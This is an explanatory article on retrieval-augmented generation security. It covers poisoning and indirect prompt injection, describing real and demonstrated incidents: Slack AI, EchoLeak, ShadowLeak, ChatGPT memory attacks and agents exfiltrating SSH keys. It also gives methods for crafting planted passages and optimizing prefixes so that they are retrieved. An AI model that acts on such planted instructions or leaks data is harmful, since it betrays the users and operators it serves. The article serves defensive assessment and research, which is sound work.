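# Retrieval-augmented generation: attacks through planted text, narrowing of answers, and when to turn retrieval off

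## What retrieval adds to a language model

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model reads text from an outside source before answering a question. A search step finds the text, which may come from a company's files, the web or notes that the system saved during earlier conversations. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term for a system that joined a text generator to a searchable copy of Wikipedia. The alternative is closed-book answering, in which the model relies on information stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

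### One question, step by step

Suppose a customer asks a shop's help desk, which runs on such a system, "How long do I have to return a laptop?" Software has already split the shop's documents into passages, each usually a paragraph or part of a page. Passage length is a compromise, because the central point gets lost in long passages and short ones split up ideas, as Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Lewis and colleagues split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. All the text that a system can look up is called its corpus.

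An embedding model then converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the text's meaning, so that similar texts lie close together. These lists are long. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, whose search component Lewis and colleagues adopted, worked with 768 numbers per passage. When the question comes in, the system embeds it as well, and the retriever, the component that picks passages, looks for the nearest ones. A common measure of nearness is cosine similarity:

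cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

Here q and p are the embeddings of the question and the passage, each a list of numbers. The dot product q · p is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. If each list is treated as an arrow in space, |q| and |p| are the lengths of the arrows (the square root of the sum of squares). A value of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

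This example ranks three invented passages, using embeddings shortened to three numbers. The question's embedding is (4, 3, 0), which has length 5.

| Passage | Embedding | Dot product | Length | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Customers can send a notebook computer back up to 30 days after delivery." | (3, 4, 0) | 24 | 5 | 0.96 |
| B: "Every laptop battery carries a two-year warranty." | (12, 0, 5) | 48 | 13 | 0.74 |
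| C: "Visitors return their passes at reception." | (0, 3, 4) | 9 | 5 | 0.36 |

Passage A ranks first. Without the division by length, B would have ranked first because its list contains bigger numbers. Many systems scale every embedding to length 1 in advance, so the dot product and the cosine give the same ranking. The system then passes the k highest-ranked passages, called the top-k, to the model. With k = 2, the shop's model receives A and B but not C. Karpukhin and colleagues give 20 to 100 as the usual k, while Lewis and colleagues trained with 5 or 10.

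An embedding summarizes a passage before anyone has asked a question about it, so it loses detail. Many systems therefore add a reranker, a second and slower model that reads the question and each candidate passage together and reorders the retriever's results. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, using 1,000 trivial queries of the form "who likes X" over 46 short documents, with two right documents for each query. The best embedding models found fewer than 60 percent of the right documents in their top two results. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read all the documents and queries at once, as a reranker would, got every query right.

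Finally, software pastes the surviving passages into the prompt along with the question and the operator's instructions, and the model writes its answer. The 2020 design handled this step a little differently, and its formula makes the stakes plain:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) × p(y | x, z), summed over the top-k passages z

The probability of an answer y to a question x is a sum over passages, each weighted by the retriever's score for it, p(z | x). Passages outside the top k contribute nothing. Current systems usually paste in all k passages together and let the model weigh them, but passages below the cutoff still have no effect. The model can also draw on what it learned in training. When none of the retrieved passages contained the right answer, Lewis and colleagues' system still gave it 11.8 percent of the time on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries.

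### Searching by words instead of meaning

The older way to pick passages is keyword search, and its standard formula is BM25. For each word t of the question, BM25 adds to a passage's score

IDF(t) × f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L))

where f is the number of times the word occurs in the passage and L is the passage's length divided by the average length. IDF, the inverse document frequency, is high for words that few passages contain, so a product code weighs far more than "the". The constant k₁ controls how quickly repetition stops paying, and b controls how much a long passage loses for its length. (This k₁ has nothing to do with the k of top-k.)

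BM25 does badly on the laptop question. Passage A holds the answer but contains neither "return" nor "laptop", while B and C each contain one of those words. Karpukhin and colleagues give a similar example, in which a question asks about the "bad guy" in a film and the passage uses the word "villain". On Natural Questions, their embedding retriever put a passage with the answer in its top 20 for 78.4 percent of questions, against 59.1 percent for BM25. BM25 did better on another set, SQuAD, by 68.8 to 63.2 percent. They attribute this partly to people having written the SQuAD questions while looking at the passage, which led them to use its wording.

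Later comparisons have not settled whether BM25 or embeddings work better for retrieval. BM25 scored almost perfectly on Weller and colleagues' "who likes X" task, but lost more than 89 percent of its score on the small version when the items were replaced with synonyms; a Qwen3 embedding model lost 38.9 percent. In code search, *Embeddings vs. Grep* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the reported lead of embeddings to the test set-up. On one set of queries, the lead shrank from 0.121 to 0.034, on a ranking score from 0 to 1, when BM25 could index whole files instead of fragments. When the researchers described the same code change in two ways, BM25 ranked the right file first for one wording and embeddings did so for the other. Nothing they tried could predict which retriever would do better on a given query, but a fixed combination of the two did better than either alone.

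Such combinations are now common. *TechRAG* (2026), a typical example built for technical literature, runs embedding search and BM25 side by side, merges the two lists by rank, and sends the result to a reranker. The model may also run the search itself. An agent, meaning a model that calls tools in a loop, chooses its own search terms, reads the results, and searches again if it needs to. Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grep All You Need?*, gave agents 116 questions about long saved conversations. When results were delivered straight into the prompt, plain keyword matching beat embedding search for every combination of model and surrounding software, by 1.7 to 23.3 percentage points. When the agent had to open a file to read the results, embedding search did better in five of ten combinations. Anyone assessing a RAG system should therefore find out early how it searches, since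 a passage that ranks high under one method may not be found by another.

### Where the text comes from, and what it is good for

Three kinds of source matter in practice. A private document store holds manuals, policies, tickets or emails from staff, customers and suppliers. Anyone who can publish a page can add to the live web. Agent memory differs from the other two because the system writes it. The model saves a note about a conversation or a finished task, and the retriever brings the note back later. A retrieved text that the same model wrote earlier is a self-authored source, and it can carry an old mistake or an outsider's text into new conversations.

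One good reason to accept these dependencies is that retrieval can keep a model's answers current. Lewis and colleagues asked their system to name the holders of 82 political offices that had changed hands between 2016 and 2018. With a Wikipedia index from the matching year, it answered 70 percent correctly for 2016 and 68 percent for 2018. With the wrong year's index, it answered 12 percent or less correctly. The team switched the index without retraining the system.

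Retrieval also helps with rare facts, which appear too seldom in training data for a model to retain. On Natural Questions, the 2020 system scored 44.5 percent with a generator of 400 million parameters, while closed-book models with 11 billion parameters scored 34.5 and 36.6. Current models are far stronger, so the gap has probably narrowed for well-known facts. But a larger model does not help with private facts that were absent from its training data, such as the shop's return policy. Finally, retrieval lets a system cite the passage behind an answer. A reader can open the passage and check the answer against it, though the passage itself may be false.

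Lewis and colleagues considered the "human-writable" store an advantage because people could correct the system by editing text, but this also lets an outsider change the system's answers.

### One stream of tokens

A language model receives its whole input as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments it processes and generates. Markers in the sequence label the operator's instructions, the user's message, and the output of tools such as a search. The model should use a retrieved passage as information and never follow instructions in it, but nothing enforces the labels. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued that a model does not distinguish between data and instructions because it only ever predicts the next token.

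That title refers to an older flaw, in which text typed into a web form ran as a command in the site's SQL database. Programmers learned to fix the command's structure before adding the user's text, so the database couldn't run that text as code. This fix depends on SQL's grammar, which a parser can check. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that natural language has no such grammar. Training also teaches models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

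In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how models internally represent role labels. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on identical text wrapped in different role markers, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the markers. They then marked an entire conversation about gardening as user text. Style still outweighed the label, with the probes scoring the parts written like the model's own reasoning at 85 percent for reasoning and 2 percent for user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2 percent where the probes found the least role confusion to 70 percent where they found the most.

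How well models can learn to resist injected instructions is in dispute. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible in models that map instructions and data into the same space without an enforced separation. Other researchers are trying to build in that separation. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) trained two small models to take operator, user and assistant text in separate streams, and they resisted injected instructions better than single-stream versions trained on the same data. *ASIDE* (2025) measures such gains with a test that places an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of the input. A model scores well if it follows the instruction in the instruction part and ignores it in the data part.

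Ordinary models have meanwhile become much more resistant to planted instructions. Claude Opus 5 followed them in none of 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, and in 2.0 percent of cases on a broader test that allowed attackers 15 attempts. These results are consistent with the impossibility proof, which rules out a guarantee but leaves open how low the rate can go. Even if the 129 scenarios were independent trials, zero successful attacks would be compatible with a true rate of about 2 percent.

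### Poisoning, injection and repetition

Suppose an outsider can add one page to the shop's document store. Planted text is text that an attacker has put where the retriever may find it, and it can do two things.

Poisoning means planting false or misleading content so that the model repeats it. The outsider's page, written like a policy document, states that customers have 7 days to return a laptop. The retriever selects it, and the model tells the customer "7 days", accurately reporting the passage it was given.

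In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a text, and the model carries them out when it retrieves and reads that text. A page about returns, for example, may say nothing false about them but include a sentence telling the model to send every customer with a return to a certain phone number. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named this attack in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it on Bing's chatbot, among other systems. Most earlier work on hostile prompts had assumed that the user was the attacker, but in this attack the user is the victim and the attacker never uses the system directly.

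Mu and colleagues describe two conditions for successful poisoning: the text must rank high enough to be retrieved, and it must then override the model's prior knowledge. Injected text must also be retrieved, but the model then has to act on it instead of believing it. Progress on injection therefore does little against poisoning, because a model that ignored every instruction in a passage would still have to take facts from passages for retrieval to be useful. The two attacks can be hard to tell apart, however. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, and that spotting them becomes as hard as spotting a lie. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses "poisoning" more broadly, for any malicious text inserted before retrieval, even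 if it carries instructions.

The usual measure for both is the attack success rate, the share of attacked questions on which the attacker gets the chosen result. If the shop's tester asks 50 questions about returns and 40 answers say "7 days", the rate is 80 percent. The rate means little without the test conditions, such as how many attempts the attacker had and whether the attacker knew the questions in advance. Xu and colleagues found that 31 of 64 attack papers aimed at broad effects, such as on all future questions about a topic, but only 2 of 56 defence papers addressed attacks that broad.

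The other problem, output homogeneity, does not require an attacker. It occurs when answers to the same or similar questions repeat the same claims, names, sources or topics. The shop wants this repetition when customers ask about its return policy. But when they ask which laptop to buy, retrieval will tend to return the same few passages each time, and the answers will tend to name the same few brands. Lewis and colleagues did find more varied wording with retrieval than without it, but they measured variety across many different questions, each with its own passages, so their result does not show what happens when many people ask the same question.

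Planted text and repetition are both problems because a handful of passages out of millions shapes the answer. Karpukhin and colleagues' corpus had 21,015,324 passages, and a top-k of 20 selects about one in a million of them. An attacker only has to get a passage ranked above the twentieth, however many honest passages the corpus holds. The passages that aren't retrieved have no part in the answer, however varied or well founded they are.

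The operator of such a system must decide whether to keep retrieval, restrict it to certain sources or questions, or turn it off. The shop's system needs retrieval to answer questions about the shop's own policy, so the shop has to decide who may write to the document store. A web search doesn't help a model rephrase a sentence, and it may expose the model to planted text. Most questions fall between these two cases, and the decision depends on how much accuracy retrieval adds, how easily an outsider can get text into the top-k results, and how much retrieval narrows the range of answers.

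## Finding out who can write to the sources

An assessment starts with a list of every path by which outside text reaches the system, because an outsider needs one of these paths to plant text. In 42 of the 64 attack papers that Xu and colleagues surveyed, the attacker acts before retrieval, by adding content to the store. Only 4 of the 56 defence papers focus on that stage.

The tester needs four facts about each path. The first is who can write to it, which often includes people without an account. The second is how long the text stays, since weeks may pass before someone asks a question that retrieves a planted passage. The third is whose questions can retrieve it, because a file that only its author can search endangers nobody else. The last is what the system can do after reading it. A model that only writes text can mislead a reader, but one that can also open links, send messages or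 run code can cause harm before anyone reads the answer.

### Shared channels and documents

Slack is a workplace chat service, and Slack AI answers questions from a company's messages. *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes an attack that the security company PromptArmor demonstrated in August 2024. A tester created a public channel with no other members and posted an instruction in it. Another user had stored an API key, a password for software, in a private channel. When that user asked Slack AI for the key, the retriever returned both messages, because it searches every public channel in the workspace, including those the user has never joined. The model followed the instruction and displayed a false error message with a link for logging in again. The link's address contained the key, so clicking it would have sent the key to the attacker. The answer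 cited only the private channel, so it gave the victim no way to trace the instruction to its source.

Slack first replied that the evidence was insufficient and that all members are meant to be able to search public channels. The second point fairly describes the reading rules, and the attack broke none of them, since the user was allowed to read both messages. But no rule depended on who had written the messages. Slack later patched the flaw, according to the OECD's *Slack AI Vulnerability Exposes Private Channel Data* (2024), an entry in its AI incident database.

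On the day PromptArmor reported the problem, Slack AI also began to draw on uploaded files and connected Google Drive documents. PromptArmor had already finished testing, but thought it highly likely that an employee could bring in an attack by uploading someone else's PDF. The attacker would not need a Slack account. Reading the file first may not help, since Trend Micro's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part III* reports that ChatGPT could extract and act on text hidden by a Word document's formatting.

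A list of files can also miss planted entries. An attacker can write part of an ordinary document so that the model mistakes it for a separate search result. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, calls this *False RAG Entry Injection*. The false result can have its own title, author and date. It isn't in the store's index, so monitoring tools miss it and an administrator can't delete it directly.

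### Email

Anyone who knows an email address can write to its mailbox. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs found that one email was enough to extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a user's mail and files. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls the fault an "LLM scope violation", in which text from outside the company made the model use data from inside it.

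*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack. The email sat in the mailbox until the user asked Copilot about something sensitive and the retriever returned the email. Its instructions made Copilot put the sensitive details into the address of an image in its answer. The user's software loaded the image automatically, which sent the details to the attacker. Three safeguards failed. A filter for injected instructions missed the email because it read like a request to a human colleague. A second filter removed links from answers but missed one way of writing them. A rule limiting where images could come from allowed a Microsoft Teams service, which fetched the attacker's address on Copilot's behalf.

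Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published it in June as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips such links and images from incoming external content. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity and knew of no attack on customers, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

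The same work describes ShadowLeak, in which an email with hidden instructions made ChatGPT's Deep Research tool search a Gmail inbox and send what it found to an outside address. The attack worked every time the researchers tested it. The request came from the provider's servers, so the victim's company might find no trace of it in its own logs. In January 2026, the developer Simon Willison recorded another case, in which the email assistant Superhuman AI sent the contents of dozens of sensitive messages to an attacker's Google Form. Superhuman issued a fix.

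### Web pages, comments and code

A site's owner is rarely the only person who can write on it. *HackedGPT* (2025) describes how the security company Tenable put instructions in the comments under its own test blogs and asked ChatGPT to summarize the posts. ChatGPT passed the page to a second model, SearchGPT, which followed the instructions. In another test, Tenable built a site on an obscure subject and waited for the search index to include it. A question about the subject then triggered the planted instructions, even though the user hadn't named any site. The site showed the instructions only to OpenAI's browsing software, so a person checking the page would not have seen them.

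OpenAI isolated SearchGPT from the user's saved memories, presumably to contain this kind of attack, but ChatGPT reads SearchGPT's replies as part of the conversation. Tenable's planted text made SearchGPT end its reply with instructions for ChatGPT, which followed them and saved a new memory. That memory made ChatGPT leak private information in every later answer. Tenable reported the memory flaw in December 2024, and its advisory, *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, lists no fix. By November 2025 Tenable had worked with OpenAI to fix some of the seven flaws it had found, but several demonstrations still worked on ChatGPT 5.

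Planted text can also succeed without giving any instructions. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested three open systems that run many searches and write a report with citations. They gave each system 176 questions on 11 topics, such as antivirus software, brunch and cancelling a contract. Between 17 and 23 percent of the retrieved addresses belonged to sites where users write the content, mostly Reddit. In each system, at least 10 of the 11 topics had a user-written page that turned up for two or more questions.

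For each topic, the researchers chose the user-written page that the system retrieved most often. Whenever the search returned it, their software added about 13 words recommending an invented product, restaurant or service to the search snippet. They posted nothing on the live web. The success rate is a product of two parts:

P(named) = P(page returned) × P(named | page returned)

Co-STORM's search returned the altered page in 60.6 percent of runs, and 50.6 percent of the reports from those runs named the invented item, so about 31 percent of all its reports named it. The figure was 37 percent for STORM and 22 percent for OmniThink. The paper's abstract gives higher figures, 38 to 51 percent, which cover only the runs in which the search returned the altered page.

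These results depend on the test conditions. The thirteen planted words are about half the length of a typical snippet, which makes them prominent. But when the systems read whole Reddit threads, with about 130 words planted at the end of up to three of them, they still named the item in 30 to 53 percent of the runs that returned an altered thread. The results also varied by subject. An invented roadside-assistance service appeared in 45 to 100 percent of the exposed reports, and an invented cryptocurrency in 0 to 30 percent. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, wrote the reports. A current model may be less likely to include the planted item, but a better model would not change which pages the search engine returns.

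Zhang and colleagues could not run the attack on commercial products without publishing false text, so they counted citations instead. User-written sites made up 12.1 percent of the citations in Gemini Deep Research but only 3 of 748 (0.4 percent) in OpenAI Deep Research. Two products that both search the web can therefore differ greatly in who can write to their sources.

Text on such sites can last a long time. Zhang and colleagues note that hundreds of articles on Russian history that one editor had invented stayed on Chinese Wikipedia for more than a decade.

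The people who can write to a coding assistant's sources include everyone who writes a library, example or manual it reads. Willison describes a PromptArmor demonstration in which a poisoned integration guide on the web led Google's coding tool Antigravity to leak data. Xu and colleagues list other research attacks that steer generated code through planted examples, documentation or dependencies.

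### Why memory is different

Deleting a web page or email ends an attack that depends on it, but an assistant with memory may already have saved a copy of the text. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely says that a user prefers to forward invoices to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, while one with memory may save the preference and apply it to every later invoice, long after the email has left its context. The saved record also looks more trustworthy than the email did, because it appears to describe the user's wishes.

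Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, demonstrated the problem on ChatGPT in 2024. After a user asked ChatGPT to view one malicious link, the Mac app sent the attacker all of the user's later messages and ChatGPT's replies (Schneier, 2024, *Hacking ChatGPT by Planting False Memories into Its Data*).

Published attacks on agent memory differ in the access they require. AgentPoison (2024) assumes that the attacker can put records directly into the agent's memory or knowledge base, as a dishonest insider or someone who has compromised the database could. MINJA (2025) needs only the access of an ordinary user, who gets the agent to write the harmful record itself over several turns of conversation. This is a concern wherever one user's conversations produce records that another user's questions can retrieve. MemoryGraft plants false records of past experience, which the agent later retrieves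 as examples to follow.

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker even less access, with control of only one document that the user asks the assistant to read. They combined a reusable template with 700 pairs of documents and false memories. When the assistant managed its own memory, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8 percent of the false memories about the user's preferences and beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most resistant of six models, saved 64 percent of these and 6.5 percent of the false memories meant to change how an agent acts.

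The false memory's later effect depended on the subject of the conversation. A separate model that selected relevant memories retrieved it for 90 to 98 percent of related requests, but for only 3 to 18 percent of unrelated ones. Measured from reading the document to changed behaviour, attacks on preferences and beliefs succeeded in 41 to 74 percent of related conversations and in at most 1 percent of unrelated ones. So a planted memory can take effect weeks later, but mostly when the user returns to its subject. Some assistants, including ChatGPT, put all saved memories into every conversation, which removes the protection that selective retrieval gives. Even then, the models acted on a memory unrelated to the task in at most 17 percent of cases.

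Yang and colleagues compared five memory systems. They planted instructions in one result that an agent read in its first task, then let the agent continue with ordinary tasks. They repeated the test with text that another model had improved by trial and error against each memory system. The table gives percentages for GPT-5.6 Luna. The first three columns of figures refer to the original text.

| Memory system | Runs that stored the text | Later tasks that retrieved it | Runs that acted on it later | Runs that acted on the improved text |
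|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99 | 90 | 46 | 71 |
| Memora | 98 | 86 | 39 | 67 |
| Graphiti | 98 | 33 | 25 | 30 |
| Letta | 99 | 65 | 17 | 51 |
| Mem0 | 61 | 57 | 15 | 40 |

Mem0 saves selected facts instead of whole sessions, which is probably why it stored the text less often. This protection is limited, because the improved text still got into Mem0 in 77 percent of runs, and *MemPoison* (2026) presents an attack designed to survive such selection. Graphiti stored nearly everything, but the short facts it returned often left out the planted part. A tester who looked only at what a memory contains would have rated Graphiti and A-MEM as equally exposed.

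The attack weakened when Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 48 harmless conversations. The agent using Letta never acted on the planted text, while the agent using Memora did so at least once in 45 percent of runs, but in only 5 percent of later tasks. Testing on an empty memory can therefore overstate the risk to a user with a long history.

Planted text also spread. An agent that acted on it often saved a note about what it had done, creating a self-authored source that contained the same instruction. With the improved text in A-MEM, 63 percent of the later tasks that retrieved planted text got at least one such copy, and 13 percent got only copies, so deleting the original record would not have helped in those cases.

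Some of the earlier attacks were less practical. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) points out that one web-based attack, Zombie Agents, had to get the same text stored hundreds of times, which simply removing duplicates would prevent. The newer attacks need only a single reading. Saving and retrieving freely helps agents with long tasks, so operators have a reason to allow it, but *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that it also gives attackers more openings.

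### Attacks seen in use

All the cases so far are demonstrations by researchers. The clearest evidence of real use comes from marketing. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, designed to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. The companies had put the prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, which free tools can generate. Clicking a button opened the assistant with the prompt already filled in, combining a request for a summary with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

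Microsoft counted attempts and did not measure how many succeeded. It reports that results varied between assistants and over time, and that several behaviours no longer worked in Copilot after Microsoft added protections. The path is easy to overlook because the text arrives as the user's own message, which a filter on retrieved pages does not check. Retrieval happens later, when the assistant looks up what it saved.

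After Zhang and colleagues released a draft of their paper, moderators of Reddit communities about medical supplements said that people were already posting text there to influence AI answers, and the moderators changed their rules. The researchers then simulated such an attack with 460 questions about supplements. In 46 of its reports, or 10 percent, the agent recommended a compound that does not exist. Triedman told Indicator, a publication about digital deception, that one run of such an attack costs about two cents.

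The known real cases involve promotion, while the data thefts were demonstrations. This is weak evidence that nobody has stolen data this way, because a victim might have nothing to report. In the demonstrations, Slack AI cited the wrong source, and ShadowLeak could take data without leaving a record in the company's logs.

### A completed map for one help desk

The shop from the earlier example has extended its assistant, which now answers customers in chat and drafts email replies for staff. It can look up orders, issue return labels and search the web, and it saves a note after each case. The entries below are invented.

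| Path | Who can write | How long text stays | Whose questions retrieve it | What the assistant can do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy manual | Four editors, and suppliers whose PDFs they upload | Until an editor replaces it | All customers and staff | State terms that customers rely on |
| Staff channel | All employees and two contractors | One year | All staff | Put internal details or links into a draft |
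| Customer email | Anyone with the address | Two years | Staff handling similar cases | Look up orders and put customer data into a draft |
| Chat attachments | Any customer | 30 days | That customer only | Look up that customer's order, issue a label |
| Product reviews | Anyone with a shop account | Until a moderator removes them | Customers asking what to buy | Recommend a product |
| Web forums | Anyone who registers | Outside the shop's control | Customers with technical questions | Pass on instructions and links |
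| Public driver code | The maintainers, and anyone whose changes they accept | Until someone reverts the change | Customers with driver problems | Suggest commands that a customer will run |
| Saved case notes | The assistant, after reading any of the above | No limit | All customers and staff | Everything listed above |

Customer email is worth testing early, because anyone can send it and the assistant can access other people's orders while reading it. Staff check the drafts before sending them, but EchoLeak worked as soon as an answer was displayed, so the shop should find out whether its email program automatically loads images in drafts.

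The attachments row shows a risk only when read together with the last row. Only the customer who uploaded a file can retrieve it, but the assistant may save a note about the case, and every customer and employee can retrieve that note. A stranger with access to the chat can therefore use the notes to reach the same readers as the four editors of the policy manual. The shop can prevent this by keeping each customer's notes separate, but then the assistant can no longer use what it learned from one customer's case to solve another's.

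## Testing whether planted text gets retrieved

An operator cannot tell from write access alone whether planted text will reach the model. The text must meet the two conditions introduced earlier: the retriever has to select it, and it then has to steer the model's answer.

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes two conditions for a successful attack. The planted passage must be retrieved for the target question (the retrieval condition), and it must lead the language model to give the attacker's chosen answer (the generation condition). A passage can meet one condition and fail the other, so a tester who looks only at final answers can't tell which part of the system stopped an attack. Testing retrieval alone takes less compute because the language model doesn't have to write any answers.

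### How PoisonedRAG meets both conditions

Zou and colleagues write the attacker's aim as an optimization problem:

maximize over Γ: (1/M) × Σ 1[LLM(Qᵢ, E(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ)) = Rᵢ], summed over the M target questions

Here Γ is the set of planted passages and D is the honest corpus. E(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ) is the top-k passages that the retriever returns for question Qᵢ when it searches both, and Rᵢ is the answer the attacker wants. The bracket is 1 if the model gives that answer and 0 otherwise, so the whole expression is the attack success rate.

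An attacker who can see neither the corpus nor the model can't solve this directly. Zou and colleagues therefore build each passage from two parts, P = S ⊕ I, where ⊕ means joining the texts. A language model writes I, a short false text that supports the wrong answer. The other part, S, only has to bring the whole passage close to the question. An attacker who knows the retriever's parameters can search for the best S:

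S = argmax Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(S′ ⊕ I)), over candidate texts S′

The functions f_Q and f_T turn the question and the passage into embeddings, and Sim measures how close those embeddings are. An attacker who doesn't know f_Q and f_T uses the question as S, since no text is closer to a question than the question itself.

The simple version did about as well as the optimized one. With Google's PaLM 2 writing the answers, it succeeded on 97 percent of 100 questions from Natural Questions, 99 percent from HotpotQA (questions that need facts from several pages) and 91 percent from MS MARCO (questions from Bing searches). The corpora held between 2.7 and 8.8 million passages, and the attacker added five per question. But the system also gave the model exactly five passages per question, and on Natural Questions 96 percent of them were planted, so for most questions the model saw only planted text.

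Zou and colleagues also planted each part separately. These are their results for Natural Questions, in percent.

| Planted text, five per question | Share of the top five places | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 100 | 3 |
| Random-looking characters | 99 | 1 |
| False text alone | 48 | 69 |
| Question and false text | 96 | 97 |

The random-looking characters come from an earlier attack by Zhong and others, who showed in 2023 that a retriever could return meaningless strings for a wide range of questions. These strings can push legitimate passages out of the top-k, but they contain no answer for the model to repeat.

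The false text alone filled only about half the retrieved places, but the attack still succeeded on 69 percent of questions. On HotpotQA, the text filled 99 percent of the places and the attack succeeded every time. Someone who writes a plausible false page on the right subject may therefore need no special technique to get it retrieved.

### Getting unrelated text into the results

An injected instruction usually has little to do with the user's question, so retrievers tend to rank it low. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues tested an instruction to answer "Yes" to everything. They planted one passage per question, using 100 questions for each of 11 standard corpora. The retriever never put the plain instruction in its top five. This result doesn't conflict with the success of Zou and colleagues' false texts, which were on topic.

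Chang and colleagues then put a short prefix in front of the instruction and looked for the wording that would rank highest. For a question q, an instruction a and a prefix x, the quantity to increase is

f(x) = cos(E(q), E(x ⊕ a))

where E is the embedding model. The planted passage enters the top-k if f(x) is higher than the similarity of the k-th best honest passage. The attacker can't see that threshold and simply makes f(x) as high as possible.

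The search is "black-box", meaning the attacker can send texts to the embedding model and read the embeddings but can't inspect the model's parameters. The search starts with random prefixes, scores each one, keeps the best, and draws the next batch mostly from their tokens. Over many rounds, the passage's embedding moves towards the question's. This works partly because many embedding models roughly pool the effects of individual tokens, so a token that helps in one prefix tends to help in others.

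In the laptop example, the question's embedding was (4, 3, 0), and the two passages that the shop's model received had similarities of 0.96 and 0.74. Suppose a planted instruction has the embedding (0, 5, 12). Its similarity to the question is 15 / (5 × 13) = 0.23, far too low for it to be retrieved. If adding a prefix changes the embedding to (12, 9, 8), the similarity becomes 75 / (5 × 17) = 0.88. The planted passage then ranks second and replaces the one about the battery warranty.

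On seven of the 11 corpora, a prefix of five to ten tokens put the instruction in the top five almost every time. On MS MARCO, which was harder, a prefix of about 15 tokens typically succeeded on more than 80 percent of questions. Chang and colleagues also compared eight embedding models on one corpus of financial questions. The attack's success rate reached 100 percent on seven models and 90 percent on OpenAI's. The search cost $0.21 per question with OpenAI's model and no more than $0.76 with any model. *TROPT* (2026), an open framework for optimizing text, includes a similar attack that needs only paid access to an embedding model.

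The attack succeeded more often when the honest passages matched the question poorly, and a larger corpus gave no protection. Chang and colleagues measured the match by the similarity between the question and the fifth-best honest passage. On MS MARCO, this similarity averaged 0.75 for questions on which the attack succeeded and 0.82 for those on which it failed. On a medical corpus where the attack never failed, the average was about 0.64. An operator can calculate this similarity for every logged question without planting anything, and the questions with low values are the easiest targets. Tenable's demonstration with a site on an obscure subject, described earlier, relied on the same weakness.

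Keeping the embedding model secret helps somewhat. Prefixes built on the seven other models reached the top five results of OpenAI's model for 0 to 30 percent of questions, but prefixes built on OpenAI's model worked for 60 to 100 percent of questions on six of the other seven. An attacker who has to guess would probably start with a popular model.

Chang and colleagues also tested complete systems on a real employee's messages from the Enron email collection. They wrote ten questions about common topics in the messages and planted one email for each. Several GPT-4o agents working together ran code from the planted email and sent out the user's SSH keys, which give access to other computers, in 80 percent of runs. A single GPT-4o agent did so in only 2 to 4 percent. The retriever returned the planted email every time in both set-ups, so the difference arose after retrieval.

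### When the attacker doesn't know the exact question

Each of these attacks targets a particular question, which users may word in many ways, but rewording offers little protection. In *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, Xian, Wang and colleagues (2025) joined medical questions to five kinds of planted text, including invented personal data and invented diagnoses. They tested these with three medical corpora, three embedding retrievers and five sets of questions, for a total of 225 set-ups. An attack succeeded if the planted passage ranked in the top two results, and success rates were high throughout. After GPT-4 rephrased the questions, the passages still reached the top two about 80 percent of the time in most set-ups.

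The researchers call these attacks "universal" because the planted information can be of any kind, but the attacker still has to know the question or something close to it.

Xian and colleagues explain the result geometrically. When someone adds unrelated text to a question, the embedding tends to move at right angles to the question's embedding. In the laptop example, it might move from (4, 3, 0) to (4, 3, 2). The dot product with the question stays at 25, and the cosine falls only from 1 to 0.93. Ordinary passages are often much further from the question, so the retriever returns the planted one. The attack worked better on longer questions, probably because the added text then makes up less of the planted passage.

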